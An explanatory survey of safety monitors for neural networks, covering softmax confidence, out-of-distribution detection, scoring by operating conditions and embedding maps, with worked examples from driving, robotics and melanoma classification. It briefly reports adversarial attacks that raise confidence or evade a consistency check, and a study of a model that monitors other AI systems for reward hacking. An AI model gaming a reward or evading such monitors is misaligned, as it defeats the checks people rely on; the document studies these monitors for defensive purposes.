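An attacker can deliberately raise a network's confidence. Kalita and Singh used projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. They measured the AUROC, which here is the fraction of pairs in which the clean image had higher confidence than the attacked one. When each pixel could change by at most 2/255 of its range, the AUROC was 0.370. At 8/255 it was 0.023, so the attacked image had higher confidence in almost 98% of pairs. A safety function that rejects inputs below a confidence threshold would therefore reject the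 clean images first.

Other scores can detect this attack. One checks whether the prediction changes when the image is slightly blurred, rotated or compressed, and it had an AUROC of 0.83 at 2/255. At 4/255, an attacker who knew about the check could lower its AUROC to 0.09, but only 6% of those attacks still changed the network's prediction. Kalita and Singh tried only one such attack, so a better one might evade the check and still change the prediction more often.

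Even perfectly calibrated confidence doesn't measure how bad an error would be. In the plastic bag example, suppose that driving into a pedestrian has a harm of 100 and driving into a cone has a harm of 1. The expected harm of treating the object as a bag is 0.114 × 1 + 0.042 × 100, or about 4.3. If we swapped the softmax values for cone and pedestrian, the expected harm would rise to 11.4, but the confidence would still be 0.844.

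A designer could calculate these figures from the full list of softmax values, so part of the problem comes from keeping only the highest one. But the full list contains no information about the car's speed or whether it could stop in time. A pedestrian detector that misses somebody also draws no box, so it gives no confidence score for that person.

Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Semantic Embeddings for Safety-Critical Applications*, give an example with German traffic signs. Their network was right on 99.27% of the test signs, but it sometimes classified "end of no overtaking" as "no overtaking". This mistake would probably just delay the car, while the reverse could send it into oncoming traffic. Softmax confidence caught most of the network's errors, but several had the maximum score of 1.0, so no threshold can reject them without rejecting every sign.

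### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

A natural response to these problems is to detect OOD inputs and trust the network on the rest. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this solves the wrong problem. They define the model scope as the set of inputs on which the network is correct:

D = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here f(x) is the network's prediction and Ω(x) is the right answer. Whether an input is OOD depends on the training data, while the scope depends on the particular network, and retraining the network on the same data can change it. A perfect OOD detector would therefore make two kinds of mistake:

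| | Network is right | Network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Accepts it, correctly | Accepts it (missed failure) |
| OOD input | Rejects it (false alarm) | Rejects it, correctly |

The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is also vague. Guérin and colleagues gradually brightened CIFAR-10 images, and at one brightness level the network's accuracy had dropped by about 13% but was still above 80%. It isn't clear whether those images should count as out-of-distribution, but there is a definite answer to whether the network classified each one correctly.

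To find out how much the difference matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true labels. They paired each of three familiar datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) with nine unfamiliar ones. Three of the nine contained new categories, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks. With two networks, this made 54 scenarios.

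In most of the 18 scenarios with new categories, a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar images. These scenarios should suit an OOD detector best, because the network is always wrong on new categories. The detector missed a larger share of errors in the scenarios with altered or attacked images, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

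The 7% depends heavily on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network makes 500 errors on 10,000 familiar images. If the test adds 10,000 images from new categories, the perfect detector catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. If the test adds only 500, the detector catches 500 of the 1,000 errors, or half. Unfamiliar inputs are probably rarer in ordinary use than in these benchmarks, so OOD detection could miss far more than 7% of errors.

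Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors in the 54 scenarios, and the ranking depended on whether they measured how well the monitors caught the network's errors or how well they caught OOD inputs. Outside-the-Box, which rejects any input whose embedding falls outside boxes drawn around the training embeddings, caught the largest share of the errors but not of the OOD inputs. A team that chose its monitor from OOD results could easily pick one that catches fewer of the network's errors.

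They recommend judging each monitor by the wrong predictions it discards, and fitting it only to training images that the network classifies correctly. For a simple version of Outside-the-Box, leaving out the misclassified images raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% without changing the precision.

Errors on familiar inputs occur in medical images as well as small photographs. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (the 2024 benchmark) found them in networks that outline organs and tumours, especially on its Covid and kidney tumour datasets. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that popular detectors don't measure unfamiliarity properly. Some flag an input as OOD when the prediction is uncertain, and others when the embedding is distant, but both can happen with familiar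 inputs.

There is still a good argument for detecting OOD inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) emphasises that evidence of a system's safety applies only to the conditions it covers. In the paper's example, a car developed for Europe meets a Chinese traffic sign. The network might classify the sign correctly, but the engineers have no test results to support relying on its answer, so rejecting the sign could be sensible. The paper also uses "OOD" more broadly than Guérin and colleagues do, to include parts of the operating domain that the network has learned badly. This brings the term closer to model scope, but it doesn't make those parts easier to find.

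### Why confidence is hard to beat

Softmax confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2017 as a baseline for detecting errors, has all these weaknesses, but newer scores mostly haven't replaced it.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, ran the largest early comparison of methods for detecting a classifier's failures. Four research communities were working on this problem, but they tested their methods in different ways and rarely against each other. The study ran the same tests on methods from all four, using six datasets, including wildlife photographs and tissue samples. Some tests used new images from the training distribution, while others used corrupted images, new varieties of a known class (such as an unfamiliar breed of ape) or entirely new classes.

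The main measure was the error rate on accepted images, averaged over all possible confidence thresholds. On new wildlife photographs, plain softmax confidence gave an error rate of 6.2%. Averaging the softmax over 50 passes with random parts of the network switched off lowered it to 5.3%. ConfidNet, which adds a part trained to estimate confidence, had a rate of 14.3%, and two other methods that learn a confidence score had rates of about 10%. No published method beat these softmax baselines across the whole range of realistic failures.

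One exception was ConfidNet, which did better than plain softmax on the tissue samples, with and without a shift. Another was that methods designed for OOD detection did best on images from completely different datasets, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles. On corrupted images and new varieties of known classes, the softmax baselines usually beat the OOD methods by a wide margin.

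Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding makes confidence look worse at detecting errors than it is. Very high softmax values can round to exactly 1, which erases the differences between them. For one large network on CIFAR-10, switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95. Rounding may also explain some of the errors made with maximum confidence in the traffic sign study.

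More recent results are mostly similar. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) found that scores designed for OOD detection do poorly at choosing which predictions to reject. In 2026, Kalita and Singh compared confidence with the check for whether a prediction changes when the image is blurred, rotated or similarly altered. On clean images, the check did worse on average in every family of networks, despite taking 8 to 15 times as much computation. Averaging confidence over shifted and mirrored copies of the image beat plain confidence for one family (AUROC 0.939 against 0.920), but the average is still a softmax score.

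*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports a broader test on ImageNet classifiers under 77 distribution shifts. For one of the networks, confidence had an average AUROC of 0.854. The best score based only on embeddings had 0.826, and a widely used distance to the training data had 0.423, worse than chance. *ShiftGuard* (2026) is much weaker evidence because it used one training run on CIFAR-10 and no distribution shift, but its distance-based methods also failed to guarantee an error rate below 5% from 250 calibration images. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) reports that even classifiers trained to reject inputs work better when the part that learned to reject is discarded and the softmax is used instead.

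This is probably because many alternatives repeat what confidence already contains. Kalita and Singh proved that a small alteration can change the prediction only if the gap between the top two raw scores is small compared with how far the alteration moves the scores. On clean images, the scores moved about as far for right predictions as for wrong ones, so the check mostly detected small gaps, which confidence already reflects. Shin and Kim make a similar argument about distances. They argue that training pushes the differences between classes into the directions that the last layer uses, and confidence already reflects those.

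A confidence score loses information because it compresses a whole embedding into one number. In a network with 768 numbers in its embedding, a small change along any one of 767 independent directions leaves the confidence almost unchanged. Shin and Kim combined confidence with a distance that measures some of this missing variation. The combination matched or beat confidence alone in 382 of 385 cases on their main measure, but the gains were modest. The average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.855 for the network above, and from 0.832 to 0.841 for a network with weaker confidence scores.

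### When confidence is good enough

Softmax confidence is probably a good enough safety score for a factory camera that sorts parts under fixed lighting, if all mistakes are about equally serious, nobody is trying to fool the camera, and the factory has labelled images from the same production line. The network has to assign every part to a class, so every possible error comes with a confidence score. The engineers would still have to check that wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones for each type of part, and recalibrate the scores if anyone will read them as probabilities.

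A pedestrian detector on public roads meets almost none of these conditions. The weather changes, errors range from harmless to fatal, and the most dangerous failure may produce no score.

The network's task also has to match the unsafe event. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a model that looks for misbehaviour by other AI systems and reports its confidence in each verdict. Its confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones well for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), with an AUROC of 0.878. For social bias, the AUROC was 0.355, and the most confident tenth of the verdicts were all wrong. The general question put to the model didn't describe social bias, so its confidence applied to a different question.

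When only some of the conditions hold, confidence can still be part of a safety score. In their combined score, Shin and Kim gave confidence a weight of 0.95 for networks whose confidence already ranked errors well, and 0.70 for those whose confidence ranked them worst. They chose these weights using only clean validation images, so a team can do the same before it has seen any shifted data. Any more elaborate score is also worth testing against plain confidence, with the same network and the same labelled failures, because it may well perform worse.

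## Scoring by operating conditions

The first way to build a separate safety function is to use the conditions in which the network is working, such as the weather, the type of road or the speed of an obstacle, instead of its confidence score. Engineers record these conditions for every test, find where the failures cluster, and score a new situation by how often the network failed in similar conditions. They don't need access to the network's inner layers, and a safety team can read the result as a list of conditions and failure rates.

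### Reweighting the test results

O'Brien starts by dividing the space of possible conditions into regions r₁, …, r_D. Every situation falls into exactly one region, so the probability of a harmful failure in use is:

P(harm) = Σ p(r_d) × P(harm | r_d)

Here p(r_d) is how often region r_d occurs in use. Engineers can estimate this without running the network, for example from a city's weather records. They can't observe P(harm | r_d) before deployment, so they substitute the rate from their tests. If h_d of the n_d tests in region r_d ended in harm, the formula becomes:

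P(harm) ≈ Σ p(r_d) × h_d / n_d

This substitution assumes that the network's failure rate in each region is the same in use as in testing. It reweights the test results, so if a region made up 5% of the tests but will make up 40% of the situations in use, each result from that region counts eight times as much as it did in the test average.

O'Brien defines ML Dependability as the probability that the network completes its task without causing harm in the stated conditions. The same sum gives this probability when successes replace harmful failures. The corresponding probabilities of task failure and harmful failure are called Task Undependability and Harmful Undependability.

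The frequencies p(r_d) matter only for predictions about a whole operating domain. To score a single situation x, a safety function can look up the region that contains x and return:

s(x) = 1 − h_d / n_d

### The robot arm

O'Brien tested the formula on a simulated robot arm that moves along a line from 0 to 50 inches. An obstacle crosses the line from right to left, with its lower edge 25 inches from the robot's base. Each second, a small network receives the goal, the robot's position, and the obstacle's position and speed, and moves the arm 5 inches forward or back. Each run lasts 100 seconds even if the arm reaches its goal sooner, so the arm can complete its task and still hit the obstacle.

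Three conditions varied between runs: the obstacle's speed (0 to 10 inches per second), its starting time (0 to 10 seconds) and the goal (0 to 50 inches). O'Brien drew 100,000 combinations uniformly from these ranges. The network succeeded in 90.35% of runs, and the rest were the task failures (4.18%) and harmful failures (5.47%) reported earlier.

Task failures occurred only when the obstacle moved at 0.80 inches per second or less. The network had learned to wait for the obstacle to pass, and a very slow obstacle left too little time to reach the goal. Harmful failures occurred only when the goal was 38.47 inches or more. About 23% of the runs had such a goal, and roughly a quarter of those ended in a collision. Training had penalised a collision by 50 points and rewarded reaching the goal with only 30, but the network still learned a bad trade-off. It also had no clock input, which O'Brien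 thinks contributed to both kinds of failure.

To make predictions, O'Brien divided each of the three ranges into ten equal parts, which gave 1,000 regions with about 100 tests in each. Suppose the goals in use come only from 30 to 50 inches, while the speeds and starting times stay as they were. Regions with goals below 30 inches drop out, and the others become 50/20 = 2.5 times as common. All the harmful failures lie in the regions that remain, so the predicted rate is:

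5.47% × 2.5 ≈ 13.7%

If the goals come only from 0 to 30 inches, the predicted rate is zero. O'Brien ran another 100,000 simulations for each of these cases and for two more in which slow obstacles were more common. Each prediction was within two percentage points of the observed rate.

This was an easy test, because the simulator stayed the same, O'Brien had recorded every condition that varied, and the new frequencies were known exactly. Even so, averaging within regions can produce wrong predictions. In the region with goals from 35 to 40 inches, the tests included both safe goals below 38.47 inches and dangerous ones above it. If collisions were spread evenly over the dangerous goals, about 7% of the runs in this region would have ended in a collision. The formula would then predict a 7% collision rate for a robot whose goals all lie between 35 and 38 inches, where the tests found no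 collisions. Smaller regions reduce this error but need more tests.

### Clipping the goal

O'Brien turned the cluster of harmful failures into a safety function by hand. Whenever the goal exceeded 37.97 inches, the function passed 37.97 to the network instead. That limit is half an inch below the lowest goal that had led to a collision. In effect, the goal is the safety score, and the fallback is to shorten the goal.

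This function cut harmful failures to 0.007%, or about 7 runs in 100,000. Task failures rose slightly, but the success rate also rose, to 95.19%, even though the network was no longer given the more distant goals. With a shorter goal, the network waited for the obstacle to pass and then moved the arm as far forward as it could, often reaching the original goal anyway. O'Brien doesn't expect safety functions to increase success in general.

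The 100,000 new runs in the retest used the same conditions in which O'Brien had found the failures and chosen the limit. They are good evidence that the clipping works in those conditions, but not that it would work with a larger obstacle or a second one, which might cause collisions at shorter goals where the function does nothing.

Even within the tested ranges, the 0.007% collision rate is an average. According to O'Brien's thesis, the seven remaining collisions occurred when both the goal and the obstacle's speed were at their maximum. Only 1% of the runs had a goal above 45 inches and a speed above 9 inches per second. If a factory used the robot only in those conditions, the seven collisions would imply a rate of about 0.7%, a hundred times the average.

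### Choosing which conditions matter

Three numbers describe a run of the robot arm, but nobody can list everything that affects a pedestrian detector. The 2022 study by O'Brien and colleagues (first released in 2021) therefore selects conditions from the data. It uses a pretrained detector and Berkeley Deep Drive, a large set of images from American roads.

O'Brien and colleagues began with nine conditions for each pedestrian: the time of day, the weather, the type of scene, the brightness of the image, the brightness of the pedestrian's box, whether the pedestrian was in the road, and three counts of the people in the image. With ten levels for each numerical condition, there are 10.8 million possible combinations. The test set contained 11,653 pedestrians, so almost every combination would have contained no pedestrians.

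To shorten the list, they used mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is zero if the two are independent. They added one condition at a time, each time choosing the condition C with the highest value of:

I(miss; C) − Σ I(C; S)

Here "miss" is whether the detector missed the pedestrian, and the sum covers every condition S already on the list. The subtraction penalises conditions that overlap with those already listed. Image brightness ranked first, followed by whether the pedestrian was in the road and then the type of scene. Time of day ranked only fifth, probably because it overlaps with brightness, and weather wasn't in the top six.

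Keeping too few conditions would hide real differences between situations, while keeping too many would leave regions without tests. To choose the number, they split the test set in half at random 50 times and used one half to predict the detector's miss rate on the other. Three conditions gave the smallest average error, 0.63%. These were brightness, with ten levels, position, with two, and type of scene, with three. Together they make 60 regions, called the context subspace. They assumed that the detector would miss everyone in any region without tests.

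The main experiment divided another 70,000 Berkeley images into four operating domains, by day or night and by small or large groups of people. The share of pedestrians the detector found ranged from 47% to 87%. The predictions were off by at most about 2.5 percentage points for pedestrians outside the road and by 2 to 5 points for those in it. All the predictions for people in the road were too pessimistic, because only 484 of the test pedestrians were in the road and many of their regions were empty. Pessimistic errors are safer than optimistic ones, but the predictions were least accurate for the people the car is most likely to hit.

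The method did less well on two datasets from other sources: JAAD, with images from North America and Europe, and Cityscapes, with images from 50 German cities. Most predictions were off by about 10 points. They were too low for JAAD and too high for Cityscapes, so subtracting a fixed margin would not correct both. The new datasets used different cameras, which the 60 regions don't account for. More generally, this kind of selection can't find a condition that barely varies in the test set, however much it matters elsewhere.

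### The melanoma classifier

The same ranking can reveal that a network relies on something it shouldn't. In the O'Brien thesis, a network learned to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, from the HAM10000 set of skin images. On test images from the same set, it had an AUC of 0.852. (AUC is another name for AUROC.)

O'Brien ranked six conditions by how much they revealed about the classifier's errors. Image saturation (how vivid the colours are) came first, ahead of the patient's sex and age, although sex and age are related to the risk of melanoma and saturation has no clinical meaning. In the training images, every melanoma had a saturation between 0% and 38%, while harmless marks ranged from 0% to 70%. A network could therefore do fairly well by treating vivid images as harmless. The AUC was at most 0.74 on test images with a saturation below 25%, where this shortcut helps least, and at least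 0.93 on those above 25%.

This suggested that the classifier would do badly elsewhere. On SIIM-ISIC, a set of 33,126 images from six medical centres, its AUC was 0.599, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The drop fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the second set also differed in lighting, equipment and image size. Changing only the saturation of the same images would test the cause better. Still, the ranking provided a useful warning without needing any images from the new centres.

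### Frequencies and conditions in use

Reweighting requires knowing how often each region occurs in use. In the Berkeley experiment, O'Brien and colleagues got these frequencies by counting the labelled pedestrians in the same images whose results they were predicting. A company planning to enter a new city would have to estimate the frequencies. The invented detector described earlier misses 2% of pedestrians in dry weather and 20% in rain. If the company's estimate of the share of pedestrians who appear in rain is off by 10 percentage points, its predicted miss rate is off by 1.8 points. For JAAD, O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the frequencies of brightness and scene as if they were independent, which would be wrong if residential streets were darker than city streets.

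If the company already has images from the new city, it can check the prediction directly. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) describes how to estimate a network's accuracy by labelling a small, carefully selected sample of data from the setting where the network will be used. O'Brien's thesis also includes predictions made from unlabelled images, using embeddings instead of recorded conditions.

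A safety function that scores single situations doesn't need the frequencies of the operating conditions, but it does need the current conditions. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a car could warn its driver when it enters a context where the detector performs poorly. Their context subspace would be hard to use for this because one of its three conditions is whether the pedestrian is in the road, which the car can't determine for a pedestrian it hasn't detected. The car could use the worse of the two failure rates, in the road or out of it, for the current brightness and scene, but that would cause more false alarms.

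Other conditions are visible in principle but hard to recognise. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, could identify 232 conditions, including road markings, signs and kinds of weather, from ten camera images of each. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the main condition in 73% of the images, though newer models may well do better. Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for a sensor in a car, since a missed condition could let the car drive itself where it shouldn't, but good enough for checking routes in advance, when people can correct the mistakes.

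### Monitoring the operating domain

In the car and aviation industries, a system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions engineers design it for. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture (2026)* describes how researchers once used the ODD only to state where a vehicle may operate, and now also use it for monitoring and fallback decisions during the drive.

Experts usually write the limits of the domain by hand. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive them from recorded conditions instead. Each record i gives a new situation x an affinity αᵢ(x), which is 1 if the conditions are identical and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. The overall affinity is:

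α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

If two records give affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 and all the others give 0, the overall affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The score falls gradually, so a system can issue a warning before it leaves the domain.

The affinity score also handles gaps in the data better than a convex hull, which is a simple boundary around all the records. Christensen and colleagues tried both on data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, after removing the records from one region. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the points in the missing region, while the affinity score accepted 4.2%.

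Affinity shows whether engineers have data from similar conditions, not whether the system worked in them. Christensen and colleagues point out that unsafe conditions stay inside the domain if they are common in the records. O'Brien's failure rates measure how often the system failed, but they are informative only where there are enough tests. A designer could use the failure rate where affinity is high and the fallback everywhere else.

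*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor that learns directly from failures. The monitor groups similar conditions and represents each group by a typical example, such as clear weather, a city street, daytime and an image contrast of 0.67. It learns a readable rule for each group that predicts whether the perception system will make an error. Engineers can also calculate the error rate in each group, with a margin for the limited number of examples. Unlike O'Brien's fixed regions, the groups can change as new data arrive. Salvi and colleagues report that, on the driving data they used, the monitor improved safety more than existing monitors did while keeping the system available for use.

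Limits that aren't based on failures can be much less useful. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The monitor rejected an image if the aircraft's position or angle was outside the range for a normal approach. Only 64% of the original training images met these limits, so the researchers removed the rest before training the network.

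The network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The monitor rejected some of the images the network got wrong (4.6% of the test set), but also many that it got right (15.9%). The error rate among the accepted images was therefore 15.6 / 79.5, or 19.6%. Rejecting a fifth of the images at random would have left it at 20.2%, so the monitor did hardly better than chance. An unusual approach angle is evidently a poor predictor of whether this network will find the runway. There may still be good reason to reject such images, since the system was not designed for them.

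The stated domain also required clear daylight and no fog or rain, but the dataset had no record of the weather, so the monitor couldn't check this. When Dario and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to the test images, the network's error rate rose to 29.3%. The recorded position and angle of the aircraft stayed the same, so the monitor would have accepted the same images as before.

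## Scoring from the network's inner representations

The second way to build a safety function is to compare the embedding of a new input with the embeddings of known cases. An embedding comes from the image itself, so it may well change in fog even if nobody recorded the weather, as was the case with the runway monitor. This method requires access to the network's inner layers, but the network computes the embedding anyway.

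The simplest versions measure only how familiar an input is, and an unfamiliar input isn't necessarily unsafe. O'Brien's embedding map also uses the network's test results, so it can flag familiar inputs on which the network tends to fail.

### Measuring familiarity

One option is to measure how far a new embedding is from its nearest neighbours among the training embeddings. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, do this in four steps:

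1. Run the training images through the network and scale each embedding to length 1, which gives z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖.
2. Compute the scaled embedding of the new image in the same way.
3. Find its distance rₖ to the k-th nearest training embedding, and use s(x) = −rₖ as the safety score.
4. Set the threshold so that it accepts a large share of familiar images, such as 95%.

Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for a network trained on CIFAR-10. They found that without the scaling in step 1, the method works poorly on the embeddings of an ordinary classifier.

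The Mahalanobis distance summarises the training embeddings instead of storing them all. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced the standard version for neural networks. It represents each class j by its mean embedding μⱼ and uses one covariance matrix C to describe how embeddings spread around their class means. The squared distance to class j is:

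Dⱼ(x) = (φ(x) − μⱼ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (φ(x) − μⱼ)

The safety score is minus the smallest Dⱼ(x). Multiplying by C⁻¹ makes a deviation count for less in directions where known embeddings vary more. This works best if each class forms a Gaussian cloud and all the clouds have the same shape. The 2018 method also nudges the input towards the nearest class before measuring the distance and combines the distances from several layers.

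A range monitor is simpler still. For each neuron i in a layer, it records the lowest value mᵢ and the highest value Mᵢ that occurred on known inputs. It accepts a new input only if every neuron satisfies:

mᵢ − δ ≤ φᵢ(x) ≤ Mᵢ + δ

where δ is a small margin. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, point out that such a monitor assumes nothing about how the values are distributed and never rejects an input that engineers used to build it.

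For a small example, suppose that embeddings contain only two numbers, and that five known images of pedestrians have the embeddings (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 3), (4, 5) and (5, 4). The mean is (3, 3). Each number has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1.6, so they tend to rise together. Three new images give these results, without scaling or a margin:

| Image | Embedding | Distance to second-nearest known image | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Range monitor |
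|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 4) | 1.00 | 0.56 | accept |
| B | (2, 4) | 2.24 | 5.00 | accept |
| C | (6, 6) | 2.24 | 5.00 | reject |

A and B are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but B combines a low first number with a high second one, which none of the known images do. B's squared Mahalanobis distance is nine times A's and twice 2.5, the largest value for any known image. The range monitor accepts B because each number is normal on its own. The nearest-neighbour distance also ranks A as the most familiar, but setting a useful threshold for it takes more data. The five known images are 2.24 away from their second-nearest neighbours, so a threshold that accepted them would accept all three new images.

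### Variations on the range monitor

A single range per neuron also works badly when known embeddings form separate clusters, because the resulting box includes the empty space between them. Outside-the-Box, the monitor that did well in the comparison by Guérin and colleagues, sorts the embeddings of each class into clusters and draws a box around each cluster.

Another variation records only whether each neuron is on or off, where "on" usually means above zero. The monitor stores every pattern that occurs on known images and rejects a new image if its pattern differs from every stored pattern in more than a chosen number of neurons. In the example, both neurons are on for every image, so this monitor would accept A, B and C.

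*Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2021) presents a monitor that counts the neurons whose values are within two standard deviations of their mean for the predicted class. The monitor rejects the image if there are too few. At similar false-alarm rates, it mostly matched or beat Outside-the-Box at detecting classes left out of training.

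Detection also depends on the choice of layer. On handwritten digits, the voting monitor detected 44.6% of the unfamiliar digits using the network's fifth layer and 73.5% using its eighth. Using layers five to eight together raised this to 80.0%, but the share of alarms that were false also rose, from 6.4% for the eighth layer alone to 9.8%. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that both monitors sometimes detect too little or raise too many false alarms for industrial use.

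*Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent method, which follows paths with just one neuron from each layer. The search for these paths starts with a random one, changes one neuron at a time and keeps each change that helps the path detect more anomalies. The paper reports better results than earlier detectors on attacked images, unfamiliar images and noise. But the search needs examples of anomalies, while the distance methods need only familiar data.

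### The embedding map

O'Brien's embedding map replaces the question of familiarity with a record of where the network failed. The thesis describes it, as do O'Brien, Bukowski and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction*. For a network that decides whether an image shows a pedestrian, it works as follows:

1. Run a labelled test set through the network. Record each image's embedding and outcome: a pedestrian found, a pedestrian missed, a false detection or a correct "no pedestrian".
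2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the outcome from the embedding. Each branching point compares one number in the embedding with a cut-off, and the fitting procedure chooses the number that gives the most information about the outcome. The tree has at most ten levels.
3. Each leaf of the tree now corresponds to a region of the embedding space. Calculate the share of its test images on which the network failed. If this is more than half, mark the leaf as a failure leaf.
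4. Mark the tested region in each leaf by recording the lowest and highest test values of the numbers that the tree used to reach it.
5. Send each new image down the tree. If it lands outside the tested region of its leaf, its outcome is "unknown". If it lands inside the tested region of a failure leaf, reject the network's prediction.

O'Brien calls the tested region a convex hull, but the formula describes a box, like the one a range monitor uses. The box restricts at most ten numbers, while the embeddings in the experiments had 1,664 or 4,096. An image can therefore be very unusual in the other numbers and still count as inside the tested region. O'Brien also warns that an attacked image might fall inside it.

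The experiments covered three tasks: recognising pedestrians in small image patches, recognising melanoma, and telling animals from objects. For each task, O'Brien trained three standard networks (VGG, AlexNet and DenseNet), built the map from one dataset and tried it on others. He tested the pedestrian networks on Cityscapes and JAAD, the melanoma networks on SIIM-ISIC, and the animal networks on CODaN and CIFAR-10.

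O'Brien measured how well the map separated right predictions from wrong ones with the F1 score:

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Here a is the number of right predictions accepted, b is the number of wrong predictions accepted (missed failures), and c is the number of right predictions rejected (false alarms). A perfect safety function scores 1. Keeping every prediction is one baseline. The other is to reject as many predictions as the map does, but choose those with the lowest softmax confidence. These are the results for all 15 cases, with the failure rates worked out from the scores for keeping everything:

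| New data | Network | Failure rate | Keep everything | Reject by softmax | Reject by map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIIM-ISIC | DenseNet | 41% | 0.741 | 0.646 | 0.822 |
| Cityscapes | DenseNet | 24% | 0.863 | 0.809 | 0.902 |
| SIIM-ISIC | AlexNet | 22% | 0.879 | 0.834 | 0.928 |
| SIIM-ISIC | VGG | 21% | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.905 |
| CODaN | AlexNet | 20% | 0.891 | 0.880 | 0.867 |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 15% | 0.918 | 0.910 | 0.899 |
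| JAAD | DenseNet | 12% | 0.935 | 0.901 | 0.939 |
| CODaN | DenseNet | 12% | 0.938 | 0.936 | 0.923 |
| Cityscapes | AlexNet | 11% | 0.944 | 0.932 | 0.920 |
| JAAD | AlexNet | 10% | 0.949 | 0.932 | 0.915 |
| CODaN | VGG | 10% | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 10% | 0.949 | 0.943 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 8% | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Cityscapes | VGG | 7% | 0.962 | 0.954 | 0.949 |
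| JAAD | VGG | 6% | 0.971 | 0.961 | 0.952 |

Using the map to reject predictions beat keeping them all in five of the 15 cases, mostly where the network did badly. This included four of the six cases with a failure rate of at least 15%. O'Brien's text gives the count as three of five, but the table has six such cases. The map also beat the softmax baseline in the same five cases and lost to it in the other ten. Rejecting predictions by softmax never beat keeping them all.

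This is partly because the F1 score penalizes a false alarm as much as a missed failure. If keeping every prediction gives a score of F, then rejecting a batch raises the score only if the share of wrong predictions in it is more than 1 − F/2. In these experiments, that threshold ranged from 51% to 63%. When the network is usually right, it is hard to find a batch with so many mistakes. In the ten cases where the map lowered the score, more than 44% of the predictions it rejected were right.

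A map with a low F1 score can still be useful. If missing a melanoma is much worse than sending a harmless mark to a doctor, it could be worth rejecting a batch in which only 20% of the predictions are wrong. That would require a cut-off below one half for marking failure leaves.

### When the outcome is unknown

O'Brien's safety function accepts images whose outcome is unknown, on the assumption that the network classifies them correctly. This assumption is poor when the new data differ greatly from the test data. The animal networks were trained on daytime images of 96 × 96 pixels, while CODaN includes night images and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 × 32 pixels, which O'Brien enlarged.

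On CODaN, AlexNet failed on 20% of images, and 15% of all images fell outside the tested regions. If the network got all of those wrong, the safety function would miss at least three quarters of its failures. O'Brien attributes most of the failures on these datasets to images outside the tested regions. The safety function accepted these images even though the map had in effect marked them as unusual.

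Rejecting every unknown image isn't always better, as another use of the map shows. O'Brien also used it to predict a network's overall failure rate on a new dataset without labels:

P(failure) = Σ p(l) × P(failure | l)

Here p(l) is the share of new images that land in leaf l, and P(failure | l) is the failure rate of the test images in that leaf. The reweighting works as it does for operating conditions, with leaves in place of conditions such as rain or darkness. O'Brien made each prediction twice, counting unknown images first as successes and then as failures.

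For all three networks, counting the images that the map left unknown as failures gave better predictions on both animal datasets, while counting them as successes worked better on both pedestrian datasets. For example, the map predicted that DenseNet would fail on 10% of the JAAD pedestrian images and left another 11% unknown. The real failure rate was 12%, but counting the unknown images as failures would have predicted 21%.

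A team therefore needs to know roughly how different the new data are before deciding how to treat unknown images. For a pedestrian detector, treating them as failures is the safer choice if the fallback has few drawbacks. O'Brien also suggests using the share of unknown images to judge whether engineers have tested the network enough to use it in a new place.

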